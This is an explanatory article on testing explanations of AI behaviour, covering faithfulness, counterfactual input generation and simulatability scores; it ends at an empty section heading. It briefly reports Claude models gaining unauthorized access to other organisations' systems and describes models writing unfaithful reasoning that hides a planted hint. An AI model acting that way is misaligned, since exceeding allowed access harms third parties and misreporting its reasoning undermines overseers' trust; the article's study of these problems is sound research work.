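# Using generative models to test explanations of AI system behaviour

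## What it means to test an explanation of a model's behaviour

An explanation of an AI system's behaviour is an account of why the system produced a particular output. A bank customer may want to know why a system rejected a loan application, and an engineer may want to know why a chatbot misread a piece of code. The stakes are sometimes higher. After four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems, the AI company Anthropic published an alignment assessment that depends on why the models acted as they did. Most of the systems in question are now large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Nobody programs their answers line by line, so nobody can look up the reason for an answer the way they could look up a rule in ordinary software. Any explanation of what such a model did is therefore a hypothesis,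 which may be wrong even if it is fluent.

Explanations of a model's behaviour have consequences that people can check. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, a model judges that one patient has heart disease and another does not, and the two patients' records differ only in age. Unless the answers differed by chance, age made the difference, and an accurate explanation should mention it. Conversely, if an explanation cites age as decisive, some change in age should change the answer. A researcher can check this by editing the record and rerunning the model. The model under test is called the *target model*. A *counterfactual input* is a changed or closely related version of an input, used to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

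### What counts as an explanation

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter typically writes out Pythagoras' theorem, gets 13 cm for the third side, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. Such reasoning may not show how the model got its answer. If the prompt also contains a false hint that the three sides add up to 32, a model may copy the 32 into its last step as if it had done the addition, without mentioning the hint.

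A *post-hoc explanation* is a reason the model writes after it has answered, when someone asks why. Chains of thought and post-hoc explanations are both *self-explanations*, accounts in words that a model gives of its own answer.

An explanation can also come from an outside investigator, human or machine. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one AI model investigates another's odd behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B said that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", and the investigator proposed that these names had misled Gemma.

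Other explanations concern a part of the model rather than a single answer. A neural network contains many small numerical units, called neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes using GPT-4 to write a label for every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Such a label is also a claim, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) interprets it strictly to mean that the neuron activates on all inputs that refer to a certain concept and on no others.

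All of these texts look like explanations, and people easily assume that they are. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) traces the problem to how models learn to write them. A chain of thought counts as successful if it ends in the right answer, and a model can reach that answer without following the steps it wrote down, so the objective doesn't require the model to describe itself accurately. Researchers as well as lay users mistake these texts for explanations. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% rested a central claim on the chain being a true account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

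### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard terms for this problem come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other. A system trained to imitate human-written explanations will probably produce plausible ones, but they will not necessarily be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They suggest that the worst combination may be an unfaithful explanation that the judge finds plausible.

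Jacovi and Goldberg argue against having experts read explanations and mark the unfaithful ones, because anyone who could do this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility. Comparing an explanation with the correct answer to the task fails for a similar reason, because the correct answer reflects what the model should have done, and an explanation of a mistake should describe the mistake.

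Showing that an explanation helps its users does not show that it is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights would show what the model relied on.

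Faithfulness also has several parts. Barez and colleagues require that each stated step matter to the answer, that the answer depend on the stated reasoning, and that the explanation include all the critical causes. They add soundness, meaning that the reasoning is correct by the usual standards, but waver on how strictly to require it, because an explanation can accurately describe a model's bad reasoning. An explanation doesn't need to list every internal computation, but it has to get the causally important factors right, since a reader needs them to predict what the model will do next.

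### The basic loop

Since nobody can compare an explanation directly with the model's true reasoning, testers compare its consequences with the model's behaviour. Details vary a lot between studies, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. Take an explanation of something the target model did.
2. Work out what it predicts the model would do on other inputs.
3. Generate counterfactual inputs on which it makes a definite prediction.
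4. Run the target model several times on each of them.
5. Compare the answers with the predictions.
6. Revise or reject the explanation if they disagree, and otherwise try harder cases.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) gives an example of such a test. A model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that "all birds can fly". Penguins are birds, so a reader of this explanation would expect the model to also answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" The tester then asks the model that question.

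Penguins make a good test case because they are birds that cannot fly. The explanation predicts that the model will say they can, even though that is false. If the model answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its answer counts against the explanation, because the model cannot have used a rule that covers all birds to answer the eagle question. A tester might then try a weaker explanation, such as that the model has stored facts about particular birds, and work out what that one predicts. If the model answers "yes", the explanation has survived a test, and the tester has also found a question that the model gets wrong.

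Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork. The explanation is coherent, and a reader would expect the same answer for other pork dishes. But GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.

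The *simulator* is the person or model that reads the explanation and predicts the target model's answer. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation lets a simulator predict answers to counterfactual inputs. Many inputs are useless for testing an explanation. For example, "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about whether pigs can use chopsticks, so Chen and colleagues discard such questions. Differences in background knowledge between the simulator and the target model are a harder problem. If the explanation is "omnivores can use chopsticks", a human simulator will expect "yes" for pigs, but a model that does not class pigs as omnivores could answer "no" and still be following its stated rule. Chen and colleagues tell simulators to use ordinary human knowledge wherever the explanation gives no information, because probing the model's knowledge for each question would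 take too long. This is sensible, but some failures in their test will therefore reflect a fact the model lacks rather than a false explanation.

Repeated runs matter because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Small changes in wording can also shift answers; Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that even removing a comma can do so. One changed answer after one edit is therefore weak evidence. Karvonen and colleagues collect 30 responses per prompt. Gemma misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b", a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

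A failed prediction is stronger evidence than a successful one. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a single suitable counterexample can disprove faithfulness, while proving it would require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. They also think almost no explanation would pass so strict a test, because explanations simplify and so must lose something. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model, and over what range of inputs. Researchers still disagree about whether behaviour alone can reveal faithfulness, even in degrees.

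### Behaviour, internal computation and training data

"Why did the model do that?" can be a question about at least three things: which feature of the input mattered, what the model computed internally, or what training data led to the behaviour. The loop is mainly suited to the first, which calls for a behavioural explanation. In the Gemma case, for example, the parameter names caused the error, and renaming them removed it. Karvonen and colleagues use the word "explanation" only for claims of this sort.

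An arithmetic example shows why the restriction makes sense. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) used tools that look inside the model to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path of computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A tester who only changed the numbers, without looking inside the model, would struggle to catch this difference, because both methods give the right total for most sums.

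Editing prompts is a poor way to trace a behaviour back to a model's training data. Karvonen and colleagues' investigator looked into why a model had replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB, a programming language for numerical work. It found that sine waves were a strong default, since the model also used them in other MATLAB prompts the investigator tried, but never with R or JavaScript. That default explains the behaviour well enough to predict it, but these tests don't show what in the training data produced the default.

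### Tests before large language models

Simulation tests are older than chatbots. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that their field judged explanations largely by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They thought explanations were most necessary where nobody can fully specify what a system should do, for instance because nobody can list every situation in which it might fail. Their proposals for measuring the quality of explanations included two tasks for human subjects. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the output, and say what change to the input would produce a different output. Both tasks test *simulatability*, the degree to which a person can predict what a model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate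 Equally* (2026) still uses both terms, though counterfactual simulation now usually means predicting the output for an input that someone else has changed.

In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model would give contradictory explanations for its answers. The model judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each judgement. They trained a second model to work backwards from explanations to inputs. Given a statement that contradicted one of the first model's explanations, the second model produced an input likely to elicit that statement. For two near-identical questions about a man snowboarding in midair, the first model wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" and "Snowboarding is not done outside".

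The search started from 9,824 test items and found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. Camburu and colleagues checked a sample of 100 by hand and estimated that about 443 came from realistic inputs. That is under 5% of the test items, but three attempts to find contradictions by manual scanning had found none. They noted that a contradiction does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful. The model may have detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other, in which case both explanations are faithful and the fault lies in the model's perception.

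Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, then ran the human tests with proper controls. They asked 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of models that classified film reviews and models that estimated from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000. In the counterfactual test, the students predicted the model's output for an edited input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one, so any improvement was due to the explanation. Half of the edits left the model's output unchanged, so nobody could do well by always guessing the same thing.

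Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped in any test. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points, and a method that shows a similar known case raised it by about 10 points in the counterfactual tests. The confidence intervals were wide, so the other methods may have had effects that the study was too small to detect. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions, an example of the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows their set-up to test the explanations that language models write of their own behaviour, with both people and language models as simulators.

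### From hand-written inputs to generated ones

The edited inputs were a weak point in this early work. Hase and Bansal's algorithm turned the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" into "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and they conceded that no real review would use such words. People could write better edits, but they were slow. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), paid workers rewrote film reviews to reverse the verdict without unnecessary changes. The researchers spent four weeks inspecting every rewrite, and for 60 of the original reviews they accepted no rewrite at all. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, relied on experts and needed about a person-week for 1,000 test items. *AutoCAD* (2022) warns that human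 editors also tend to make similar changes, which can introduce new misleading patterns into the data.

Gardner and colleagues considered automating the work, but saw that a program generally has to be able to do a task before it can change an input so that the right answer changes. In 2020, few programs could do the task. Polyjuice was an early *generator* (a model or procedure that produces counterfactual inputs). Its developers built it by further training GPT-2 on existing collections of edited texts. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that Polyjuice produced its edits independently of the model under test, and researchers had to pick out the relevant ones afterwards.

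Large language models can do many of the tasks, and they can also read the explanation. Chen and colleagues gave each explanation to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and prompted them to write new questions that it should help a reader answer, ten per explanation in their yes-or-no task. This tailored the inputs to each explanation's claims without anyone writing them by hand. Karvonen and colleagues also automate the rest of the process. Their investigator forms a hypothesis, edits the prompt, reruns the target model and measures the change, typically 5 to 15 times per behaviour, for about one to two dollars in total.

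## Generating inputs that put an explanation to the test

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, the explanation cites the applicant's age, and a generator rewrites the application with a different age. The rewrite can go wrong in several ways. If it also changes the applicant's job, nobody can tell which change affected the answer. If it describes a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience, the bank's model may react to the contradiction instead of the age. If it makes the applicant one month older, the answer will probably stay the same even if age matters a lot.

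A counterfactual input should therefore make the intended change, leave everything else alone, stay realistic and stay close to the original. A set of inputs should also be diverse, because ten near-copies of one question test little more than a single copy does. Each requirement has its usual measures, and each measure has a blind spot:

| Requirement | Usual measure | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
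| The edit has its intended effect | Flip rate: how often the target model's answer changes | A change to some answer other than the intended one |
| Nothing else changes | Number of differing features, or fit to a fixed template | Side effects in free text |
| The input is realistic | Perplexity: how hard the text is for a language model to predict | Fluent descriptions of impossible cases |
| The edit is small | Number of changed words or features, or similarity in meaning | A large change in a single number |
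| The set is diverse | One minus the average similarity between pairs | Variety that has nothing to do with the explanation |

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, report flip rate, similarity and perplexity together. They measure similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The perplexity of a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) is

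perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it.

Flip rate is a suitable measure for generators meant to change the target model's answer. If a generator is meant to change an attribute such as age, an unchanged answer is a finding about the target model, and testers have to check whether the edit changed that attribute.

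### Planting a cue

The simplest generator is a rule that adds a fixed sentence to a prompt. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" to a multiple-choice question. Other cues give the user's opinion or a fake answer key. The prompt with the cue is the original input, and the same prompt without it is the counterfactual. If the target model answers B with the cue and A without it, a faithful explanation of B should mention the cue.

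The two prompts differ only in the cue. Hase and Potts also reduced every question to two options, one right and one wrong, so any change of answer is a move towards the cued answer or away from it. With more options, a model could switch between two answers that were not cued.

The main difficulty is finding cues that work. One set of six cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 35% of the time on exam-style questions, and another set of six did so only 16% of the time. The unchanged answers are still useful for checking whether the model attributes its answer to a cue that had no effect. But testers have few cases to study if a model hardly ever follows cues, and Mayne and colleagues argue that frontier models are becoming less likely to follow them. Hase and Potts concede that their cues are somewhat artificial. A model that mentions planted cues may still leave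 out the ordinary factors behind its everyday answers.

A cruder method inserts a random word before an adjective or verb. Mayne and colleagues object that the inserted word is often unimportant and that the sentence may stop making sense, even if a language model screens the results.

### Changing one concept

Testers can also change something already in the prompt. In a 2025 method by Matton and colleagues, as Mayne and colleagues describe it, a language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or tumour size, and other values each could take. The method then creates a separate counterfactual input for every possible change to a single concept.

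Concepts are correlated, so changing one and leaving the rest alone can produce an unrealistic input. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to their own datasets, some of the results were impossible or close to it. One edit changed a breast cancer patient's age from the sixties to 30–39, but still had her reaching menopause at 40 or later. Another promoted an entry-level employee to executive but kept the same salary of under $3,000 a month. In a dilemma about a self-driving car, the edit swapped the passengers and pedestrians but changed nothing else, so a crash into a concrete barrier killed the pedestrians and spared the passengers. Perplexity is poor at catching these cases because the sentences read well.

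Researchers can instruct a generator to avoid impossible cases. For a set of questions about social stereotypes, Mayne and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b follow the method's steps with an added instruction to keep every case possible, which produced 2,013 pairs of inputs. This safeguard depends on how accurately the generator can judge what is possible.

### Writing questions from the explanation

Chen and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read an explanation and write questions that it should help answer, do not try to stay close to the original input. An explanation about eagles can lead to a question about penguins. They care more about diversity, which they define as

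diversity = 1 − average of α(x′, x″)

over all pairs of usable questions x′ and x″, meaning questions to which the explanation implies an answer. They calculate the similarity α in three ways. BLEU counts the runs of words that two questions share, cosine similarity compares their embeddings, and Jaccard similarity divides the number of words they share by the number of different words in the two together.

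As a baseline they used the older generator Polyjuice, which edits the original question and ignores the explanation. On yes-or-no questions the results were as follows, with diversity multiplied by 100:

| Generator | Diversity (BLEU) | Diversity (cosine) | Diversity (Jaccard) | Usable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 43.6 | 15.1 | 33.6 | 55.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 | 24.6 | 61.0 | 52.7% |
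| GPT-4 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 58.9 | 56.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mixed | 72.9 | 29.6 | 66.2 | 58.7% |

Averaged over the three measures, GPT-3.5's questions were 68% more diverse than Polyjuice's, and mixing the two prompted models added another 12%. More surprisingly, the last column shows that giving a generator the explanation hardly made its questions more likely to be usable, and over 40% of every generator's questions were unusable. Polyjuice may keep up here because it stays close to the original question, and an explanation will often cover a close variant of the question it was written for.

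A drawback of using a broader range of questions is that differences in background knowledge between the simulator and the target model matter more when a question is far from the original. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The test question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The answer depends mostly on what the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

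Annotators can disagree about whether a question is usable. One explanation compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans, and the test question was "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some annotators thought the explanation implied an answer because it showed that the model settles such questions by comparing lifespans, while others thought it didn't because it never mentioned turtles or sharks.

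Questions written from an explanation also miss the causes it omits. If a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's race but explains the refusal by income, the generator will write questions about income, and the explanation may pass. To find omitted causes, testers need inputs made without consulting the explanation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that language models probably don't produce every question an explanation is relevant to. They think users and developers should decide which range of inputs matters to them.

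### Searching for the smallest edit that changes the output

Other generators start from the output and look for the smallest edit to the input that changes it. Such an edit is itself an explanation, and it can also reveal a gap in another explanation. If changing "car" to "truck" reverses a driving decision, an explanation that leaves out the type of vehicle is incomplete.

The easy way is to ask a language model for the edit. Wang and colleagues prompted three models to find the words that most influence a classifier's prediction and replace them with alternatives likely to change it. The classifier was a separate, much smaller model, so the generators could only estimate which words mattered to it. The experiment covered English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. When the task was sorting sentences by topic, between 73% and 92% of the edits changed the classifier's answer, depending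 on the language and generator. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, only 34% to 51% did.

Wang and colleagues sort the failures into four types. In *copy-paste* errors, the generator returns the input unchanged, which happened in 6.7% of cases on the topic task and 2.1% on the other. In *negation* errors, it adds a "not" and keeps nearly everything else, which often doesn't change the label (a negated sentence about politics is still about politics). *Inconsistency* means the new text contradicts the old, for example by stating both that an event took place and that it was banned. *Language confusion* means the generator writes in the wrong language, often English when the prompt asked for Arabic or Swahili.

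An edit that only copies the original gets a perfect similarity score, so the score means little without the flip rate. On the harder task, all three generators edited too little in Swahili, so their Swahili edits were the most similar to the originals but changed the fewest answers. Writing the edit in English and then translating it usually raised the flip rate, but made the edits about 15% less similar to the originals on average.

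Nothing in this procedure guarantees that an edit is the smallest one that works. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, search more systematically, and they do so for models that write free text, which may come out differently on every run. They had GPT-2 respond 100 times to "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Most of the stories were negative in tone, but some were not. Without the word "horrible" the average tone became positive, though a good number of stories were still negative. They therefore define a change of behaviour as a score, such as average tone or the share of toxic outputs, crossing a threshold that the user picks. The search goes like this:

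1. Run the prompt several times and score the outputs with a classifier.
2. Replace one word with underscores, run the prompt again and score the new outputs. Do this for every word.
3. Record each word whose removal is enough to bring the score below the threshold.
4. Try combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, until there are five explanations or 60 seconds have passed.

Every explanation found this way is irreducible, meaning that no part of it is enough on its own. For long prompts, explanations can be made up of whole sentences instead of words.

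Underscores show the model that text is hidden, so a masked prompt is not a natural one. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that instead removes or replaces segments while keeping the text fluent, and lets the user choose the segment size. A bigger worry is that an explanation may be due to chance. Goethals and colleagues had models continue news headlines and looked for words that made the results lean right, with ten runs per prompt and a threshold of five. If a headline leads to right-leaning text 60% of the time and masking a given word makes no difference, the number of right-leaning continuations will still fall below five about one time in six. The search tries every word, so some of its single-word explanations could easily be due to chance.

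Testers who can see a model's internals have a better guide than trial and error. Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *DRIV-EX*, study a language model that reads a written description of highway traffic and decides whether a car should change lanes. They take scenes in which it makes a safe decision and look for small edits to the description that lead it to an unsafe one. Their method uses gradients, which show how a slight change to each number in the input would affect the output. It starts from the embeddings of the words in the description and adjusts them to reduce

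L = −log P(unsafe decision | description)

which makes the unsafe decision more likely. The adjusted embeddings no longer correspond exactly to real words, and swapping in the nearest real words often produces incoherent text. DRIV-EX therefore uses them only as a guide. A language model writes the description again from the start, and at each position it picks the word with the highest total for fluency, closeness to the adjusted embedding and closeness to the original word. After 15 rounds, DRIV-EX keeps the version nearest to the original among those that changed the decision.

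Cardiel and colleagues count an edit as a success only if it changes the decision, fits the template of the traffic descriptions exactly and scores at least 0.95 on BERTScore, a similarity measure. With a planner built on Llama 3, DRIV-EX succeeded in 61% of scenes and the best rival method in 49%. The figures were 69% and 43% with Mistral, and 34% and 30% with Qwen2.5. These conditions for success can conflict. One rival method, in its standard form, changed the Llama planner's decision every time, but only 33% of its edits met all three conditions. When Cardiel and colleagues adapted it to stay closer to the original text, it changed the decision in only 47% of scenes.

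One check that the edits point to real causes used a planner trained to rely on whether its own vehicle was a car or a truck. Successful edits changed that word 89.5% of the time and other words 8% of the time. With the ordinary Llama planner, the edits that led it to move right often changed the car's sideways speed. In the 19 edits most similar to their originals, speeds between −0.43 and 0 became speeds between −4.0 and −0.47, yet all 19 had a similarity score of at least 0.98. A similarity score designed for text can evidently stay high even when a number changes tenfold.

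DRIV-EX needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. It also cannot add or delete words, and Cardiel and colleagues have tried it only on these rigidly formatted descriptions.

### One change or several

Planted cues and concept edits normally change one thing at a time. Mayne and colleagues think this is not enough, because models combine features. For example, age might matter only for patients with chest pain, and an explanation could describe the effect of age correctly but get the combination wrong. They prefer to find counterfactual inputs among real records. They sort numerical features such as age into bands, remove duplicates, and look for records that differ from the original in at most two features. From these neighbours they select a group with a mix of correct answers, and they use a template to turn each record into a prompt. They took 1,000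 pairs from each of seven datasets.

This avoids the young patient with the late menopause, because no such record exists. But the method only works for subjects where somebody has collected a table of records, and it skips any record with too few neighbours, which excludes unusual cases. The records are also not all real, since the data on employees leaving their jobs is synthetic and a program generates the moral dilemmas.

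Changing two features at once makes a cause harder to isolate. If two patients differ in age and blood pressure and the model's answers differ, the cause could be either feature or the two together. To separate them, a tester needs two more records, one with only the new age and one with only the new blood pressure. With k changed features, the full set has 2ᵏ records. The in-between records may be missing from the data, sometimes because they are impossible. For example, suppose one patient is older and past menopause, and the other is younger and has not reached it. Changing only the age or only the menopausal status can produce the sort of case Mayne and colleagues want to avoid.

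The search by Goethals and colleagues gives some idea of how often single changes fall short. In their tests on political leaning and toxicity, explanations averaged 1.0 to 1.2 words, so one word was nearly always enough. In their sentiment test, which masked whole sentences, explanations averaged about 2.2 sentences. Testers who removed one sentence at a time would have missed many of these. The sentences don't necessarily interact, though, since two that each shift the tone a little may cross the threshold only together.

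Realistic neighbours are the better test of whether an explanation helps a simulator predict the model's behaviour on similar cases, since that doesn't require isolating causes. To find out whether an explanation names a particular factor that moved the answer, the tester has to change that factor alone and should then check that the resulting input is possible. The limit of two differences is a compromise between these aims, though it still allows pairs that differ in only one feature. When Mayne and colleagues allowed more distant records, explanations helped simulators less.

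### Keeping the informative inputs

An input can meet every requirement and still fail to test an explanation. For example, a simulator can use general knowledge, without the explanation, to correctly predict that a capable model will answer "no" when asked whether penguins can fly.

Besides planting cues, Hase and Potts have a language model write variations on existing questions, guided by six hand-written examples. Some variations ask the same thing about something else, such as a mixture of gases instead of minerals, and others reverse the question by changing "most" to "least". They then keep only the questions on which the target model's answer differs from the simulator's own. On these, a simulator that simply gives its own answer will always mispredict the target model's, so it has to find clues in the target model's reasoning.

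Keeping only the questions on which the simulator and the target model disagree makes a test more sensitive but less representative. The remaining questions overrepresent the target model's mistakes and oddities, so a score on them is weak evidence of how well the explanations work on ordinary questions. The selection also depends on the simulator, since a different one would disagree with the target model on different questions. And if the target model answers some questions more or less at random, many of those will pass the filter even though no explanation could predict the answers. Running the target model several times on each question would identify most of these.

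Mayne and colleagues filter more lightly. The correct answers vary within each group, which makes it harder for a simulator to do well by always giving the same answer. But they keep questions that the simulator could get right without the explanation, so they also have to measure how well it does without it.

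## Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts behaviour

In a simulation test, a simulator reads an explanation of one of the target model's answers and predicts the model's answers to counterfactual inputs. Some researchers report how often these predictions are correct, while others report how much more accurate they are than the simulator's predictions without the explanation. The choice of measure strongly affects whether models' explanations look poor or useful.

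### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues report how often the predictions were correct. They count only the inputs to which the explanation implies an answer, and define

precision = (inputs on which the target model gives the implied answer) ÷ (inputs to which the explanation implies an answer)

Suppose a generator writes ten questions to test an explanation, and the explanation implies an answer to six of them. Precision covers only those six, so if the target model gives the implied answer to five, precision is 5/6, or about 83%.

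An explanation can reach high precision by being narrow. For example, "Muslims do not consume pork" implies answers to fewer kinds of question than "Humans do not consume meat". Chen and colleagues therefore also measure *generality*, the diversity of the questions that an explanation implies answers to, using the same diversity formula they use to compare generators. Precision and generality hardly correlated in their experiments, so a tester should measure both.

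The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading models of 2023, on two tasks. In one, the models answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether a monkey would outlive a human. In the other, they read an online post with two replies and predicted which reply people preferred.

The human simulators were crowd workers who had answered at least 9 of 11 questions correctly in an entrance test. Three of them judged each counterfactual question. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.50 on the yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 agreed with them almost as well, at 0.49. On the reply task, the workers' agreement was only 0.27, and GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.30. GPT-3.5 did worse on both tasks. Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could replace human simulators and used it for the reply task, where the scores depend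 on judgements that people often disagreed about.

Precision came out as follows, in percent:

| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Preferred reply | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations. They had expected chains of thought to be more precise because the model writes them before it answers. Easier tasks did not lead to more precise explanations either. The models were right more often on the yes-or-no questions than on the replies (76% against 67%), but their explanations were less precise on the yes-or-no questions.

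To check whether precision distinguishes good explanations from bad ones, Chen and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and forced it to defend the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2, which is below chance. This makes sense because an argument for a false answer tends to imply false answers to related questions, which the model will often answer correctly.

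Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. The ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). Noise in the ratings can't account for this, since different people's ratings correlated at about 0.38. They infer that training models to write explanations people like may not make them more accurate.

Precision is harder to define when the target model writes free text, because no explanation lets a reader predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split each explanation into small pieces of information. For example, a model may explain that its summary of a news story should include the key event and any quotes. A new story is a usable test if it contains a key event and quotes, and precision is the share of these items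 that appear in the model's summary. As a check, they gave the model the explanation when it wrote its outputs, and precision was 1.00.

Without that help, human annotators found precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of news summaries. Its explanations of medical suggestions had a precision of only 0.51 to 0.59 and were also much less general. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that medical advice depends more on small details. For example, a model may tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if the person also mentions a new high-caffeine supplement, the model may tell them to stop taking it.

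Part of the difference comes from the test itself. GPT-4 Turbo also did the splitting, and it split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. When writing new medical questions, it included every detail the explanation had cited in only 52 of 90 cases. I would therefore not read 0.5 as a reliable measurement of how well the model explains its medical advice.

The high scores for news have a different weakness. Most summaries of a news story mention its key event, so a reader needs no explanation to predict that a summary will mention it.

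### Improvement over a baseline

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers without conveying anything about the model. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that usually answers calculus questions correctly and whose "explanations" are just calculus lessons. The paper therefore uses questions with no objectively correct answer, on topics such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas, and includes a control condition without explanations.

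GPT-4 acted as the simulator. For each new question, it received ten similar questions with the target model's answers, either with or without explanations, and estimated how likely the target model was to answer yes. The targets were two open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which were small even for 2023. Averaged over twelve topics, none of the four kinds of explanation, including the target model's own step-by-step reasoning, improved GPT-4's predictions compared with the control without explanations.

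Mayne and colleagues build the control into the score. The same simulator makes each prediction twice, once without the explanation and once with it. *Simulatability gain* is the difference:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

A simulator that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, however good the explanation is. *Normalised simulatability gain* allows for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

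normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the simulator has gained 8 of a possible 30 points, so the normalised gain is 8/30, or about 27%. The same 8 points from a baseline of 90% would be a normalised gain of 80%. A score of 1 means that the simulator predicted everything correctly with the explanation, 0 means that the explanation left accuracy unchanged, and a negative score means that it lowered accuracy. The score becomes unreliable when the baseline is very high, because a small chance difference is then divided by a small number.

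Normalised gain measures the net reduction in mistakes, so a gain of 27% might mean that the explanations corrected 8 of 30 mistakes and caused none, or that they corrected 14 and caused 6 new ones. A user would have much more reason to worry in the second case.

Testers also have to decide what the simulator sees in the baseline. Mayne and colleagues show it the original question and the target model's answer, and withhold only the explanation. They also tried a baseline in which the simulator saw only the new question. Among the Qwen 3 models, the smallest model had the smallest gain under the usual baseline but the largest gain under this one. That model gives nearly the same answer throughout a dataset, so a simulator that has seen one answer has most of the information it needs to predict the others. The sparser baseline therefore leads testers to attribute to the explanation information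 that the answer alone provides.

### Explanations that give away the answer

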